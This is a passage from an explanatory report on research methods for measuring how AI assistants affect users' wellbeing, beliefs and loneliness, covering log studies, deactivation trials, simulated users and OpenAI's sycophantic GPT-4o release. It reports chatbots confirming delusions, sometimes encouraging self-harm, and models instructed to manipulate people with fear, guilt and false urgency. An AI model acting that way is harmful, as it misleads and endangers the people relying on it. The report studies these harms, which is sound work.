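| Neutral voice, dependence | 0.0002 | 0.0036 | 0.0094 |
| Personal topics, problematic use | 0.0007 | 0.0038 | 0.0125 |
| Neutral voice, problematic use | 0.001 | 0.0042 | 0.0156 |
| Personal topics, dependence | 0.004 | 0.0045 | 0.0188 |
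| Neutral voice, loneliness | 0.005 | 0.0050 | 0.0219 |
| Engaging voice, loneliness | 0.02 | 0.0056 | 0.0250 |
| Personal topics, loneliness | 0.02 | 0.0063 | 0.0281 |

The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides 0.05 by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of even one false positive at or below 5%. With 16 tests, the limit is 0.05/16, or about 0.0031, and only the first five results pass.

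Holm's method gives the same protection but misses fewer real effects. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/16, the next with 0.05/15, and so on, and stops at the first failure. The sixth result now passes, and the seventh is right at its threshold.

The Benjamini-Hochberg method allows some false positives but limits their expected share among the significant results to 5%. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one in position k with k × 0.05/16. The last p-value that passes and all those ranked before it count as significant. All nine results remain significant under this method.

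The three loneliness results are the last in the list, so the trial's evidence about dependence and problematic use is stronger than its evidence about loneliness. The adjustment for usage time and the loss of 61% of participants could bias all nine results, and none of these methods can correct for either problem.

A correction for multiple tests also depends on which tests the researchers count. In the sycophancy trial, they applied Holm's method to the comparisons between arms within each hypothesis, but not across the four primary outcomes. The corrected p-value for the preference for human advice was 0.034, which would not be significant if the 0.05 threshold were also divided by the four primary outcomes, giving 0.0125. The lower social satisfaction (p = 0.022) was an exploratory result, so it needs a new trial that names it as the main outcome. Detecting a d of 0.20 would take about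 392 people per arm, according to the sample-size formula for single conversations.

Luettgau and colleagues did not correct for multiple comparisons, arguing that their Bayesian model is less prone to false positives. This can be true if the model is set up to treat most effects as small, which pulls uncertain estimates towards zero. With weaker assumptions, reading 20 Bayesian intervals and reporting those that exclude zero carries much the same risk of false positives as running 20 ordinary tests. Their finding that personal information made people more likely to follow advice deserves particular caution because its interval, 0.2 to 8 percentage points, only just excludes zero.

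Strict corrections also require more participants. With a Bonferroni correction for 16 tests, a trial needs about 84% more participants to keep 80% power, and each of them has to stay for several weeks. Researchers can avoid this increase by choosing one main outcome in advance.

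## Measuring people who already use the product

In most of the trials so far, people talked to an assistant because researchers paid them to. Researchers can also study people who already use a product for their own reasons. The table lists four ways to do this, from the weakest evidence about cause to the strongest.

| Method | Access | Consent | What it can show |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reading conversation logs | A company's records, or logs that users donate or agree to publish | Opt-in for donated and public logs; companies have relied on automated analysis in which nobody reads the text | What users and the assistant wrote |
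| Linking logs to surveys | Logs and survey answers from the same people | Agreement to the survey and to the link | Whether use and wellbeing go together |
| Paying users to stop | Volunteers, money and a way to check that they stopped | Informed consent to abstaining and to monitoring | The effect of the whole product |
| Randomly assigning versions | Control over which version each user gets | Opt-in, at least for experiments on wellbeing | The effect of the difference between versions |

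### Reading conversation logs

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) is OpenAI's main log study. The team ran automated classifiers on more than 3 million conversations. Each classifier used a language model to answer a question about the text, such as whether the user was seeking support or whether the assistant had used a pet name. The team kept the labels and did not read the conversations.

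The researchers focused on "power users", who had ranked among the top 1,000 users of ChatGPT's voice mode on at least one day. Among about 6,000 of these who spoke mostly English, most rarely or never triggered a given classifier for signs of emotional use. In the top tenth, these signs appeared regularly, and for a few people they appeared in more than half of all conversations. An average over all users would have hidden this group. The signs also became more frequent over time for a small share of users, but the researchers could not tell whether the model or something in the users' lives caused the increase.

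Anthropic's *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for harm more directly, in 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. It measured the potential for harm separately from signs that harm had occurred. About 1 in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, for example because the assistant confirmed a delusion. In 0.048%, users showed signs of having adopted a distorted belief, such as ending a relationship because of it. In another 0.018%, users had acted in ways that didn't fit their own values, such as sending a message the assistant had written and then regretting it. The team also looked for actual harm in conversations with only moderate potential for it, so the 0.048% is not a subset of the 0.076%.

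Sharma and colleagues think the true rates of harm are probably higher, since people who regret following advice may never return to say so. But classifier errors could also make the measured rates too high. If the classifier wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 4,000, false alarms would account for about half of the 0.048%. The team reports that over 95% of its severity ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale had only four levels (none, mild, moderate and severe). A classifier that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every rating except "severe".

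False alarms were common in a much smaller study. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to label 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Two researchers then read all 133 messages that the model had labeled as expressing violent thoughts, and confirmed 82. They also confirmed 69 of the 81 labeled as expressing suicidal thoughts. Chatbots discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help after 56.4% of those 69 messages, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm after 9.9%. Developers should fix these harmful replies without waiting for a study of their effects.

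The 19 logs are not evidence of how common delusions are among users, because the participants were volunteers and the researchers left out logs that contained no sign of delusion. The study also doesn't establish what prolonged the conversations. Conversations went on more than twice as long after messages expressing romantic interest, but growing attachment may lead a user both to write such messages and to keep talking.

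#### Public and donated logs

Researchers outside the AI companies need users to share their conversations. To build the public dataset *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) offered free access to ChatGPT to users who explicitly agreed to have their transcripts collected. However, *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) notes that heavy users dominate the data.

In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) studied how often people treat a model as an oracle, asking it for a verdict on a personal matter ("Was my manager unfair to criticize me?") instead of for points to consider. They used about 60,000 prompts from WildChat and 8,500 from a newer public dataset. They also recruited 52 people who uploaded their chat histories to a tool that used Google's Gemini to label each message. The tool did not store the text. It gave participants a file of labels and totals, which they could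 inspect before deciding whether to share it. The 52 participants donated labels for 140,834 messages sent between December 2022 and August 2026.

Among the donors' personal questions, the odds of an oracle question rose by 40% a year within the same person. At that rate, someone whose personal questions were 50% oracle questions would reach 58% a year later. As a share of all messages, oracle questions did not change significantly. Only 12 of the 52 donors correctly named the role in which they used AI most often, so logs can be a better guide to people's habits than their own reports. The sample was narrow, though, because 87 of the 139 people who qualified for the donation task did not complete it.

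These logs don't record what users believed later. If the father who asked about sugar donated his chat history, researchers could read his question, the assistant's reply and perhaps his thanks. They could not learn how certain he was a week later, or how certain he would have been if he had asked a doctor instead. They could measure the first with a survey, but they would need a comparison group to estimate the second.

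### Linking logs to surveys

Phang and colleagues invited users to take an 11-question survey in a pop-up on the ChatGPT website, and linked the 4,076 responses to account identifiers. Only about 400 respondents had mostly English conversations to analyze. Classifiers detected more signs of affection and support-seeking in the conversations of those who agreed that ChatGPT was a friend. This suggests that the classifiers were measuring something real, but it doesn't show that the conversations caused the feeling of friendship.

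For *Wellbeing and AI use* (December 2026), Anthropic surveyed 2,192 Claude users in March and 624 of them again in September, and matched their answers to usage data, according to Faisal's *Anthropic Study of 2,000 Claude Users* (2026). Wellbeing tended to be more closely linked to how people approached AI than to how much they used Claude. This could mean that deliberate use is good for people, or that people who are doing well find it easier to be deliberate.

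Users' average rating of their own capability fell from 4.21 to 4.12 over the six months. A Chinese news report on the study, 新智元's *Anthropic甩出重磅报告！用了Claude半年，有人觉得自己变傻了？* (2026), says that AI should not be blamed, because the fall was unrelated to how much people used Claude. That doesn't follow, because everyone in the study used Claude, and even light use might make people feel less capable. The fall could also have nothing to do with AI. A group of similar people who didn't use AI would help separate these explanations. The 72% who did not answer the second survey may also have differed from those who did.

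Researchers without a company's data lose even more people at this stage. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) surveyed 1,131 users of Character.AI, a companion chatbot service, and 237 of them donated chat histories. The researchers used a Heckman correction, which estimates how likely each person was to donate and adjusts the results accordingly. *Living with AI Companions* used the same method for a follow-up about a year later, when 439 of 1,182 people returned. The correction depends on modeling the decision to donate or return well. If people withheld their chats out of embarrassment, and nothing in the survey predicted embarrassment, the results could still be biased.

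Asking people for permission to collect their chats can change what they write, because they may then expect someone to read it. Guingrich and Graziano therefore asked only at the end of their trial.

### Paying users to stop

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. All used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for practical tasks, and had agreed to stop for $40 a week. With their consent, a browser extension blocked 36 web addresses of AI services and checked their ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from any device. This method does not require a company's cooperation. An OpenAI grant helped pay the participants, but the researchers say OpenAI had no role in the design or analysis.

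Over the two weeks, loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group than in the one-day group (p = 0.028). Two weeks after people could use AI again, the difference was 0.16 (p = 0.016). The p-values imply 95% intervals of roughly 0.01 to 0.19 and 0.03 to 0.30, which overlap, so the effect may not have grown. The 14-day group also reported seeing more people in person, while mood and working hours did not change significantly. Some participants said they asked relatives or colleagues for help they would normally have sought from AI.

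This is better evidence that AI displaces human contact than the MIT and OpenAI trial could provide, but attrition makes the result fragile. The final survey reached 85.9% of the 14-day group and 74.3% of the one-day group, perhaps because the first group could earn an $80 bonus and the second only $5.71. If the extra people who left the one-day group would have ended up 0.1 standard deviations less lonely than those who stayed, the effect would no longer be significant, though they would have to be about 0.85 standard deviations less lonely to reduce the effect to zero. Zhao and colleagues also reweighted the data to account for measured differences between those who left and those who stayed, and found a similar effect.

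#### When people don't do what they were assigned to do

Some people who agree to abstain will use AI anyway, and some in the comparison group will stop by themselves. In an invented experiment, 70% of one arm and 10% of the other abstain, and average loneliness is 0.06 standard deviations lower in the first arm. The assignment therefore changed the behavior of 60% of people (70% minus 10%). As with the people reached in the eight-week persuasion experiment, the whole difference must come from this 60%, so their average effect is

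−0.06 / (0.70 − 0.10) = −0.10.

This figure doesn't apply to the 30% who would have used AI in either arm, who may be the most dependent on it. The calculation assumes that nobody does the opposite of what they were assigned, and that assignment affects loneliness only through abstaining. The second assumption fails if the payment cheers people up, or if someone who goes 11 days without AI and lapses on the twelfth counts as not having abstained.

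Among participants who finished the real experiment, 81% of the 14-day group and 92% of the one-day group complied fully. The 92% abstained for only one day, so their rate shouldn't be subtracted from the 81%. If nobody in the one-day group stopped for two weeks, dividing −0.10 by 0.81 gives an effect of about −0.12 for those who complied.

#### The effect of the whole product

A developer could not tell from this experiment what to change. People who stop using ChatGPT lose its flattery, but also its useful answers and the convenience of not having to ask another person. They may also spend less time at a screen. If people became less lonely because they turned to colleagues for help, making the assistant less sycophantic might not reduce loneliness. An assistant that suggested asking a colleague might reduce it more, but the experiment did not test one.

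The result also depends on what people do instead of using AI. Participants may have spent some of the time they saved on other apps. Their friends and colleagues could still use AI, so the effect could be quite different if everyone stopped together.

### Randomly assigning product versions

A developer can measure the effect of one behavior by giving randomly chosen users a version of the assistant that differs only in that behavior, then surveying both groups. Usually only the developer can do this in an existing product, so outside researchers have to build their own versions, as they did in the three-week sycophancy trial.

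Phang and colleagues argue that users should know about any experiment on their emotional wellbeing and choose whether to join. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, participants gave explicit consent and received new ChatGPT accounts that the researchers had configured for each arm. A consent form can describe the kinds of change that might occur without revealing which version a person will get, and the researchers can explain the rest afterwards. However, people who agree to such an experiment may differ from those who refuse.

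The company should also recruit people and survey them before assigning versions. If it assigns versions first and surveys users a month later, the version may influence who answers. For instance, users who enjoy a flattering assistant might be more willing to respond. Users can also switch to a competitor or an older model, which requires the same adjustment as when participants asked to abstain don't.

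The main advantage of testing inside a product is the number of users available. Detecting an effect of 0.02 standard deviations takes 39,200 people per arm, according to the sample-size formula for single conversations. Paying them each $100, as the MIT and OpenAI trial did, would cost $7.8 million for two arms. A company with hundreds of millions of users could find enough volunteers much more easily, and could test an update on them before releasing it to everyone.

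Random assignment also makes logs more informative. Cheng and colleagues applied their oracle labels to 95,405 messages from the three-week sycophancy trial. Oracle questions made up 5.4% of messages to the sycophantic assistant, 5.5% to the challenging one and 4.4% to the balanced one. Random assignment let the researchers attribute the difference to how the assistants behaved. Sycophancy can't be the whole explanation, since the challenging assistant had nearly the same effect. The gap did not widen over the three weeks. The study measured what people asked but did not test whether they followed the answers.

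### Harms too rare for most experiments

If 3,000 people use a new version for a month and none of them suffers a particular severe harm, the developer still can't conclude that the version is safe. With a true rate of p, the chance of seeing no cases among n people is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, which for 3,000 people is 1 in 1,000. A harm that common would go unseen in about one such study in 20. Among a billion users, it would affect a million people.

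Even this limit applies only to people like the participants. If the researchers screened out anyone with a history of psychosis, the rate among people with that history could be much higher.

Comparing two versions is even harder. An experiment needs about 235,000 people per arm to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000. Paid trials and deactivation experiments can't include nearly that many people, but automated analysis of logs can. A company could assign versions to a very large group of consenting users, use classifiers to search their conversations for signs of severe harm, and compare the number of confirmed cases in each arm.

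The comparison could still mislead if people tell one version things they wouldn't tell the other. Someone who sends a disastrous message on a flattering assistant's advice may be less likely to complain to it than someone who does the same on a more critical assistant's advice. The flattering version would then look safer in the logs even if it caused just as much harm. To check, the company could contact a random sample of people from each arm, including some whose conversations the classifiers had not flagged, and ask what happened afterward.

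## Checking whether reply scores and simulated users predict real effects

Developers can't run a user study for every new version of an assistant, so they base most decisions on a proxy, an easier measurement used in place of the outcome that matters. The usual proxy is a reply score, and some developers also use language models to simulate users.

To validate a proxy, a developer tests several versions of an assistant on the benchmark, randomly assigns people to use the same versions, and checks whether differences in score predict differences in the outcome. Suppose four versions score 20, 40, 60 and 80 on a sycophancy benchmark and raise users' certainty by an average of 1, 3, 2 and 4 points. The correlation is 0.8, where 1 would mean the results lie exactly on a rising line and 0 would mean no linear relationship.

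Four versions are too few to trust that correlation. If the four rises were paired with the four scores at random, the correlation would be at least 0.8 one time in six. An approximate 95% interval can be found by converting the correlation r into z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), which has a standard error of 1/√(n − 3) for n versions. Here z is 1.10 and its standard error is 1, so the interval for z runs from −0.86 to 3.06, which converts back to a correlation between −0.70 and nearly 1. With the same correlation, the developer would need seven versions to rule out zero and 16 to rule out anything below 0.5.

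Errors in measuring people can also make a real relationship look weaker than it is. Suppose the versions' true effects have a standard deviation of 1 point, and the developer tests each version on 400 people whose changes in certainty have a standard deviation of 15. Each version's average then has a standard error of 0.75. Even a score that tracked the true effects perfectly would correlate at only about 0.8 with the measured ones, since 1/√(1² + 0.75²) = 0.8. The developer could raise this limit by testing more people on each version, but not by testing more versions.

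### What a valid proxy needs besides correlation

A correlation describes how consistently two numbers move together, not how much one changes with the other. In the example, the slope is 0.04 points of certainty per point of sycophancy, so cutting a version's score from 80 to 40 should reduce its effect by 1.6 points. The developer needs the slope to judge whether improving the score is worthwhile.

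The relationship also has to hold when the developer changes the score on purpose. For example, the more sycophantic versions might also state fewer facts, and the missing facts might make users too certain. Training the assistant to stop praising people would then lower its sycophancy score without changing its effect on users' certainty. The developer could detect this by testing versions that differ only in the scored behavior.

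If two versions have the same score but different effects, the benchmark fails to measure something that matters, such as the selective use of true facts. A relationship between scores and effects found in one set of models may not hold for other models, topics or people. A score that separates a flattering assistant from a blunt one may be useless for choosing between two candidate releases that both score near 50.

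### Accuracy under pressure and users' opinions

Naveed and Fain tested the same assistants on benchmarks and with people. They used instructions to give one model, GPT-5.4-mini, three personas. The objective persona put accuracy first, the soft-sycophantic one affirmed users before gently raising concerns, and the hard-sycophantic one never contradicted them. A baseline had no extra instruction. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common falsehoods, a scripted user kept pressing for a different answer. The share of correct final answers ranged from 81.9% for the objective persona to 8.7% for the hard-sycophantic one. On a general knowledge test without pressure, all four versions scored 53% or 54%, so the instructions changed how easily the model yielded to pressure without changing its general knowledge.

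Then 200 people in the United States each discussed three proposals with one persona. The proposals were stronger content moderation on social media, a four-day workweek and a ban on single-use plastics. Participants rated their agreement and confidence on five-point scales before and after each discussion. The last three columns of the table give percentages of discussions.

| Persona | Accuracy under pressure | Opinion changed | Opinion became more extreme | Confidence fell |
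| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Objective | 81.9% | 36.1% | 19.0% | 13.9% |
| Baseline | 59.6% | 37.7% | 28.3% | 3.6% |
| Soft-sycophantic | 44.7% | 35.7% | 28.0% | 7.0% |
| Hard-sycophantic | 8.7% | 38.9% | 26.4% | 9.7% |

The rate of opinion change did not differ significantly between personas (p = 0.671). Its correlation with accuracy under pressure was −0.68, but a 73-point difference in accuracy corresponded to a difference of less than 3 points in opinion change.

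This null result is weak evidence that the personas affect people equally. With about 50 people per arm, a simple comparison of participants has 80% power only for differences of at least 0.56 standard deviations (2.8 × √(2/50)). Even if each person's three discussions were completely independent, that limit would fall only to 0.32. In this study, differences of 0.32 to 0.56 standard deviations correspond to roughly 16 to 27 percentage points in the rate of opinion change. The two chatbots Conlon and Schwardmann compared differed in their effect by only 0.18 standard deviations.

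The rate of change also ignores direction. Compared with the baseline, the objective persona moved people 0.36 points towards disagreeing with the proposals on the five-point scale, a significant difference. So the personas probably did influence opinions differently, although the study can't show whether anyone's opinion became better founded.

Confidence fell in about 20 discussions with the objective persona and 5 with the baseline. After adjustment, the odds of a fall were 5.1 times as high with the objective persona (95% interval 1.9 to 13.6). The overall test across all four personas narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple outcomes (p = 0.056), and the average change in confidence did not differ significantly. The frequency of falls also didn't track benchmark scores, since falls were most common with the objective persona and next most common with the hard-sycophantic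 one, which is at the opposite end of the accuracy scale.

Users rated the less accurate personas higher. On five-point scales, they rated the objective persona 0.78 points less respectful than the baseline, 0.64 less satisfying and 0.52 less trustworthy. A developer who relied on these ratings would reject the persona that best resisted pressure to give false answers. Users might have been reacting to the objective persona's manner more than its disagreement, because it was also instructed to be direct and skip unnecessary praise.

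In a second experiment, 198 people revised two emails after feedback from one of the personas. Final quality did not differ significantly. The objective persona's estimated advantage over the baseline was 0.03 points on a scale from 0 to 5, with an interval from −0.13 to 0.18. The emails improved by 0.30 points on average, so the interval includes differences more than half that size. A model judge graded the emails, so this outcome is also a proxy.

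A larger study of the same design would still be an imperfect validation, because the benchmark used factual questions while people discussed policy. A more closely matched study would have people discuss the benchmark's own questions and measure whether they came to believe the false answers.

### Counting manipulative cues

In the Google DeepMind study *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. They instructed Gemini 3 Pro to steer each person's view of a public policy, a choice between two investment funds or a choice between two dietary supplements. In one arm, they told it to use manipulative tactics. In another, they gave it the same kind of hidden goal but told it not to deceive people or invent information. People in the control arm read cards that argued mostly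 for one side.

The researchers measured whether people changed sides or became more certain of a view they already held. They also offered people choices that seemed to have real consequences, such as signing a petition or donating part of a bonus payment.

A model judge checked replies in the policy conversations for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies when the AI had instructions to manipulate and in 8.8% when it did not. Yet the two AI arms did not differ significantly in how often people changed sides, strengthened their view or agreed to sign the petition. Both had larger effects than the cards on these measures. Willingness to donate did not differ significantly between any of the arms.

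This null result is much stronger than Naveed and Fain's because the study had roughly 1,100 people per arm in each subject, though it could still have missed a difference of several percentage points. The result also applies only to policy, since the instruction to manipulate did strengthen more people's views about the funds and change more people's minds about the supplements. The team counted cues only in the policy conversations, where it had validated the judge, so it can't link those effects to the cues.

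Some cues may matter more than others. In the policy conversations, belief change was more common when the model maligned other people or encouraged distrust of the user's environment, and less common when it appealed to fear or guilt. A total across all cues would mix these opposing relationships. The correlations don't show that appeals to fear backfire. The model may have used them when someone was already resisting, and the team did not correct for the number of correlations it tested.

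Akbulut and colleagues still recommend counting cues, because they consider an attempt to bypass someone's reasoning harmful whether or not it succeeds. A cue rate used to measure such attempts doesn't need to predict belief change. When the rate is used as a proxy for effects on people, validating it in one country may not be enough, since outcomes in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons.

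#### Predicting individuals and predicting averages

*The Hidden Puppet Master* tested four published methods for detecting manipulation or persuasion on 1,035 real conversations. The methods produced nine scores, and only one, a general rating of the assistant's persuasiveness from 1 to 5, correlated significantly with how much people's beliefs changed. The correlation was 0.137, so the rating accounted for about 2% of the variation in belief change.

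A developer choosing between two versions of an assistant doesn't need a proxy that predicts how much each person's beliefs will change. Suppose one version moves everyone 2 points further than the other, and individual changes have a standard deviation of about 22 points, as they did in this study. A score that separated the two versions perfectly would be very useful for choosing between them, but its correlation with individual changes would be only about 0.05, which is too low to predict who will change their mind.

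The researchers also asked four language models to predict each person's final belief from the transcript and the starting belief. Predicted and actual changes had correlations of 0.38 to 0.46, much higher than the detection methods achieved. Some of this correlation could come from the starting belief alone, since a person who starts at 95 has more room to fall than to rise. The predictions were also imprecise. Predicting that nobody would change would have been off by 15.8 points on average, compared with 14.3 for GPT-4o's predictions and 16.6 for Llama 3.1's.

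A reply's content may predict its average effect better than its manner does, based on Hackenburg and colleagues' findings on checkable claims and Conlon and Schwardmann's on supporting arguments. Both relationships still need testing on people who use new models.

### From a model's accuracy to its users' accuracy

Accuracy is easier to validate than belief change because researchers can grade both the model and the person with the same answer key. In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) first tested GPT-4o and a small version of Llama 3.1 alone on 396 multiple-choice questions on math, physics and moral reasoning from a standard benchmark. They then had people answer the questions with help from one of the models.

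GPT-4o alone was 25 percentage points more accurate than Llama alone. People using GPT-4o were only 5 to 9 points more accurate than people using Llama, depending on whether they had first tried the question themselves. The benchmark ranked the models correctly but greatly overestimated how much the choice of model affected users' accuracy.

Across questions, the correlation between the model's accuracy and its users' accuracy was about 0.45. It would have been at least 0.88 if people had been as accurate as the model on each question. Only 34% of conversations followed the pattern that a benchmark assumes, in which the user repeats the question almost exactly and accepts the model's answer. When users got a question wrong that GPT-4o always got right alone, the model had given them the correct answer in only 36% of the conversations. In the rest, it failed to do so often because the user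 had asked a slightly different question or left out necessary information. Users also corrected some of the models' mistakes, especially Llama's.

Chang and colleagues made the benchmark a better proxy by letting the models answer freely instead of with a single letter. This reduced the average difference between the benchmark scores and users' accuracy from 21 percentage points to 10.

Medical benchmarks were worse predictors in the experiment by Bean and colleagues. They tested the models on medical exam questions covering the same topics as their ten cases, and the scores were largely uncorrelated with how well people using the models did.

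### Simulated users

A simulated user might reproduce some of what happens in a real conversation, such as vague questions and missing details. Chang and colleagues tested this by having GPT-4o play a person who wanted help with each question. The table shows how closely each method's accuracy tracked real users' accuracy on questions the team had set aside.

| Method | Correlation when GPT-4o is the assistant | Correlation when Llama 3.1 is the assistant |
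| --- | --- | --- |
| Model alone, answering freely | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Simulated user with instructions only | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Simulated user trained on real conversations | 0.63 | 0.65 |

A simulated user given only instructions predicted real users' results less well than testing the model alone, mainly because it made too few human mistakes. Training it on real conversations helped a lot, but for Llama it still predicted only slightly better than testing the model alone. Bean and colleagues also tried replacing their participants with simulated ones. The simulated participants did better on the medical cases and varied less than real people, and their results correlated only weakly with those of real people.

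Simulated users can fail to predict real effects partly because models are easier to work with than real users. According to *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026), models with ordinary instruction training write predictable, cooperative and well-structured messages when they play users. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people and found that the simulators gave uniformly more positive feedback than the people did. More capable models were not reliably more realistic.

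*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that an assistant's success rate on customer service tasks varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model simulated the customer. The simulators were least accurate when simulating speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English, so a developer who relied on them could miss problems that affect those users.

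#### Simulated belief change

In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) matched each of 391 people in the UK with a simulated copy. For each of three topics, the people rated their agreement with a statement on a five-point scale, read three Reddit comments about it and rated their agreement again. Six language models then predicted each person's second rating from the same comments, the person's first rating and a profile of their demographics and personality.

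Five of the six models had no significant bias on average, but they made large errors about individuals. GPT-5 Mini's predictions were only 0.01 points too low on average, yet they missed the person's actual rating by 0.82 points. The simulated people changed their ratings more often than real people, but by smaller amounts, and they gave too many neutral answers. A developer using them might estimate the average shift about right but underestimate how extreme people's ratings are.

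The simulations also depended on knowing each person's real starting view. When the models had to generate that view from the person's profile, their predictions failed. This is a problem for developers who want to simulate users instead of surveying real people.

Models and people also respond to different kinds of argument. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) compared the two using an online debate forum and found that models gave too little weight to emotional appeals and too much to signs of credibility. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) found in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* that real people changed their beliefs less when the assistant relied more on appeals to authority, although this correlation came from small samples.

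Moore and colleagues also tested simulated users with a persuader that only repeated "This proposition is true" or "This proposition is false", followed by the proposition. Ordinary simulated users moved 7.6 points further on a 100-point scale in response to this repetition than when GPT-5 argued with them. In one conversation about internet censorship, repetition moved a simulated user's belief from 3 to 92, while GPT-5's arguments left it at 3.

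The team then built a simulated user that stores its beliefs as linked probabilities and updates them by a fixed rule after each message. Among six persuaders, repetition ranked second with the ordinary simulated user and last with the new one. A developer could therefore reach opposite conclusions about a persuader by changing the simulator. The team did not test repetition on people, so we don't know which ranking is closer to its real effect, though few people would expect repetition alone to outperform most of the leading models.

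The evidence that the new simulator is more realistic is mixed. A model judge rated its conversations 81 out of 100 for human likeness, compared with 80 for real conversations and 65 for the ordinary simulator's. But when the team tried to reproduce real people's belief changes, the two simulators had almost the same average error (0.143 and 0.145 on a scale from 0 to 1).

Tests with simulated users can give very different results from tests with real people. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), people and OpenAI's o3 tried to persuade a target to choose a particular policy. The target was either a program that responded only to relevant information or a person playing the same role. When the persuaders could not see what the target knew and valued, o3 succeeded with the program 6% of the time and human persuaders 29%. With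 human targets, o3 succeeded 51% of the time and human persuaders 34%. Each figure comes from fewer than 50 games, so o3's 17-point lead could be due to chance, but the gap between its 6% and 51% success rates is far too large for that. The researchers designed the program to test planning, not to stand in for people. A developer who used it as a safety test would have concluded that o3 was barely persuasive.

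These problems also affect ImpactBench, because Archiwaranguprok and colleagues had a model play the user in every conversation. Developers can still use simulated users to find faults, but may misjudge how often those faults occur. In the DeepMind study, the model used manipulative cues more often with simulated users than with real ones.

### Testing a proxy on the next model

A proxy can fit past results well and still fail on a new model. Chang and colleagues tested their simulator on new questions, but with the same two assistants whose conversations it was trained on, whereas a developer needs predictions about an assistant nobody has used yet.

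The developer can test for this by recording a prediction before each experiment on users. In the example with four versions, the best-fitting line predicts that a new version with a sycophancy score of 30 will raise certainty by 1.7 points. If the experiment finds a rise of 5 points, and the difference from the prediction is larger than chance would explain, the benchmark is missing something important about the new version. Each experiment also adds another version to the four in the original comparison.

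These experiments have to include versions with good scores. If the developer tests a version on people only when its score looks worrying, the experiments will miss any version that scores well but harms users.

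## Deciding whether to release a model

Before OpenAI released its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, it had conflicting evidence about the model. Its offline evaluations, which score replies to a fixed set of prompts, generally looked good. In an A/B test, which compares users given the new version with users of the old one, people seemed to like the update. But some of the staff who try out each new model thought its behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI later said it released the update because of the positive signals from users.

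None of these checks tested specifically for sycophancy. Some staff testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Other researchers at the company were studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work was not yet part of the release process. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users.

OpenAI began the release on Thursday, April 24, and completed it the next day. By Sunday it knew something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation), and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. OpenAI said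 it had 500 million weekly users. If all of them had used the new version, a harm affecting one in 100,000 would have reached 5,000 people in less than a week.

The software developer and blogger Simon Willison (2025) thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting automated evaluations and A/B tests over its expert testers. That is a fair criticism, but staff unease can't always block a release, because with enough testers someone will dislike almost any new model. A more specific fault was that the A/B test measured thumbs-up ratings, preferences and usage, all of which flattery might raise. The test already compared versions on real users, so if OpenAI had also asked consenting users in both groups about their beliefs before and after a week of use, it could have measured an effect on those beliefs, given enough users.

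Afterwards, OpenAI promised to treat problems with personality, reliability, deception and hallucination as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It began adding sycophancy tests to its release process, planned a trial phase for users who opt in, and said it would explain the known limitations of each update. These changes give more weight to scores of the model's replies and to staff judgment, but they don't commit the company to measuring changes in users' beliefs.

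### What companies test now

Earlier that month, OpenAI had removed persuasion from the risks tracked by its Preparedness Framework, the document it uses to decide which dangerous capabilities to test for and what safeguards they require. The company still restricts political manipulation through its rules for models and users, and investigates misuse. Its 28-day trial with MIT measured how a model affected people, but that model was already in use.

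Anthropic publishes sycophancy scores for new models, based on conversations in which one model plays the user and another grades the replies. Its surveys and log studies involve real Claude users but don't randomly assign them to different versions.

Google DeepMind comes closest to testing effects on people before a release. In September 2025, it added harmful manipulation to its *Frontier Safety Framework* (Google DeepMind, 2025). The framework sets "critical capability levels", at which a model could contribute to severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. A model reaches the level for manipulation if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and severe harm could reasonably follow. The company still calls this level exploratory in the April 2026 version (Google DeepMind, 2026).

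Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes an experiment with 610 people in the UK. 421 of them talked to a chatbot that had instructions to persuade them of a position and a list of manipulative techniques it could use. The other 189 read flashcards with common arguments on the topic. The researchers measured people's opinions before and after, and asked whether they would sign a petition or donate to a relevant cause. A company ethics committee, staffed and chaired by outside academics, approved the study. The chatbots influenced people significantly more than the flashcards did on most measures, but Gemini 3 Pro did not differ significantly from its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro.

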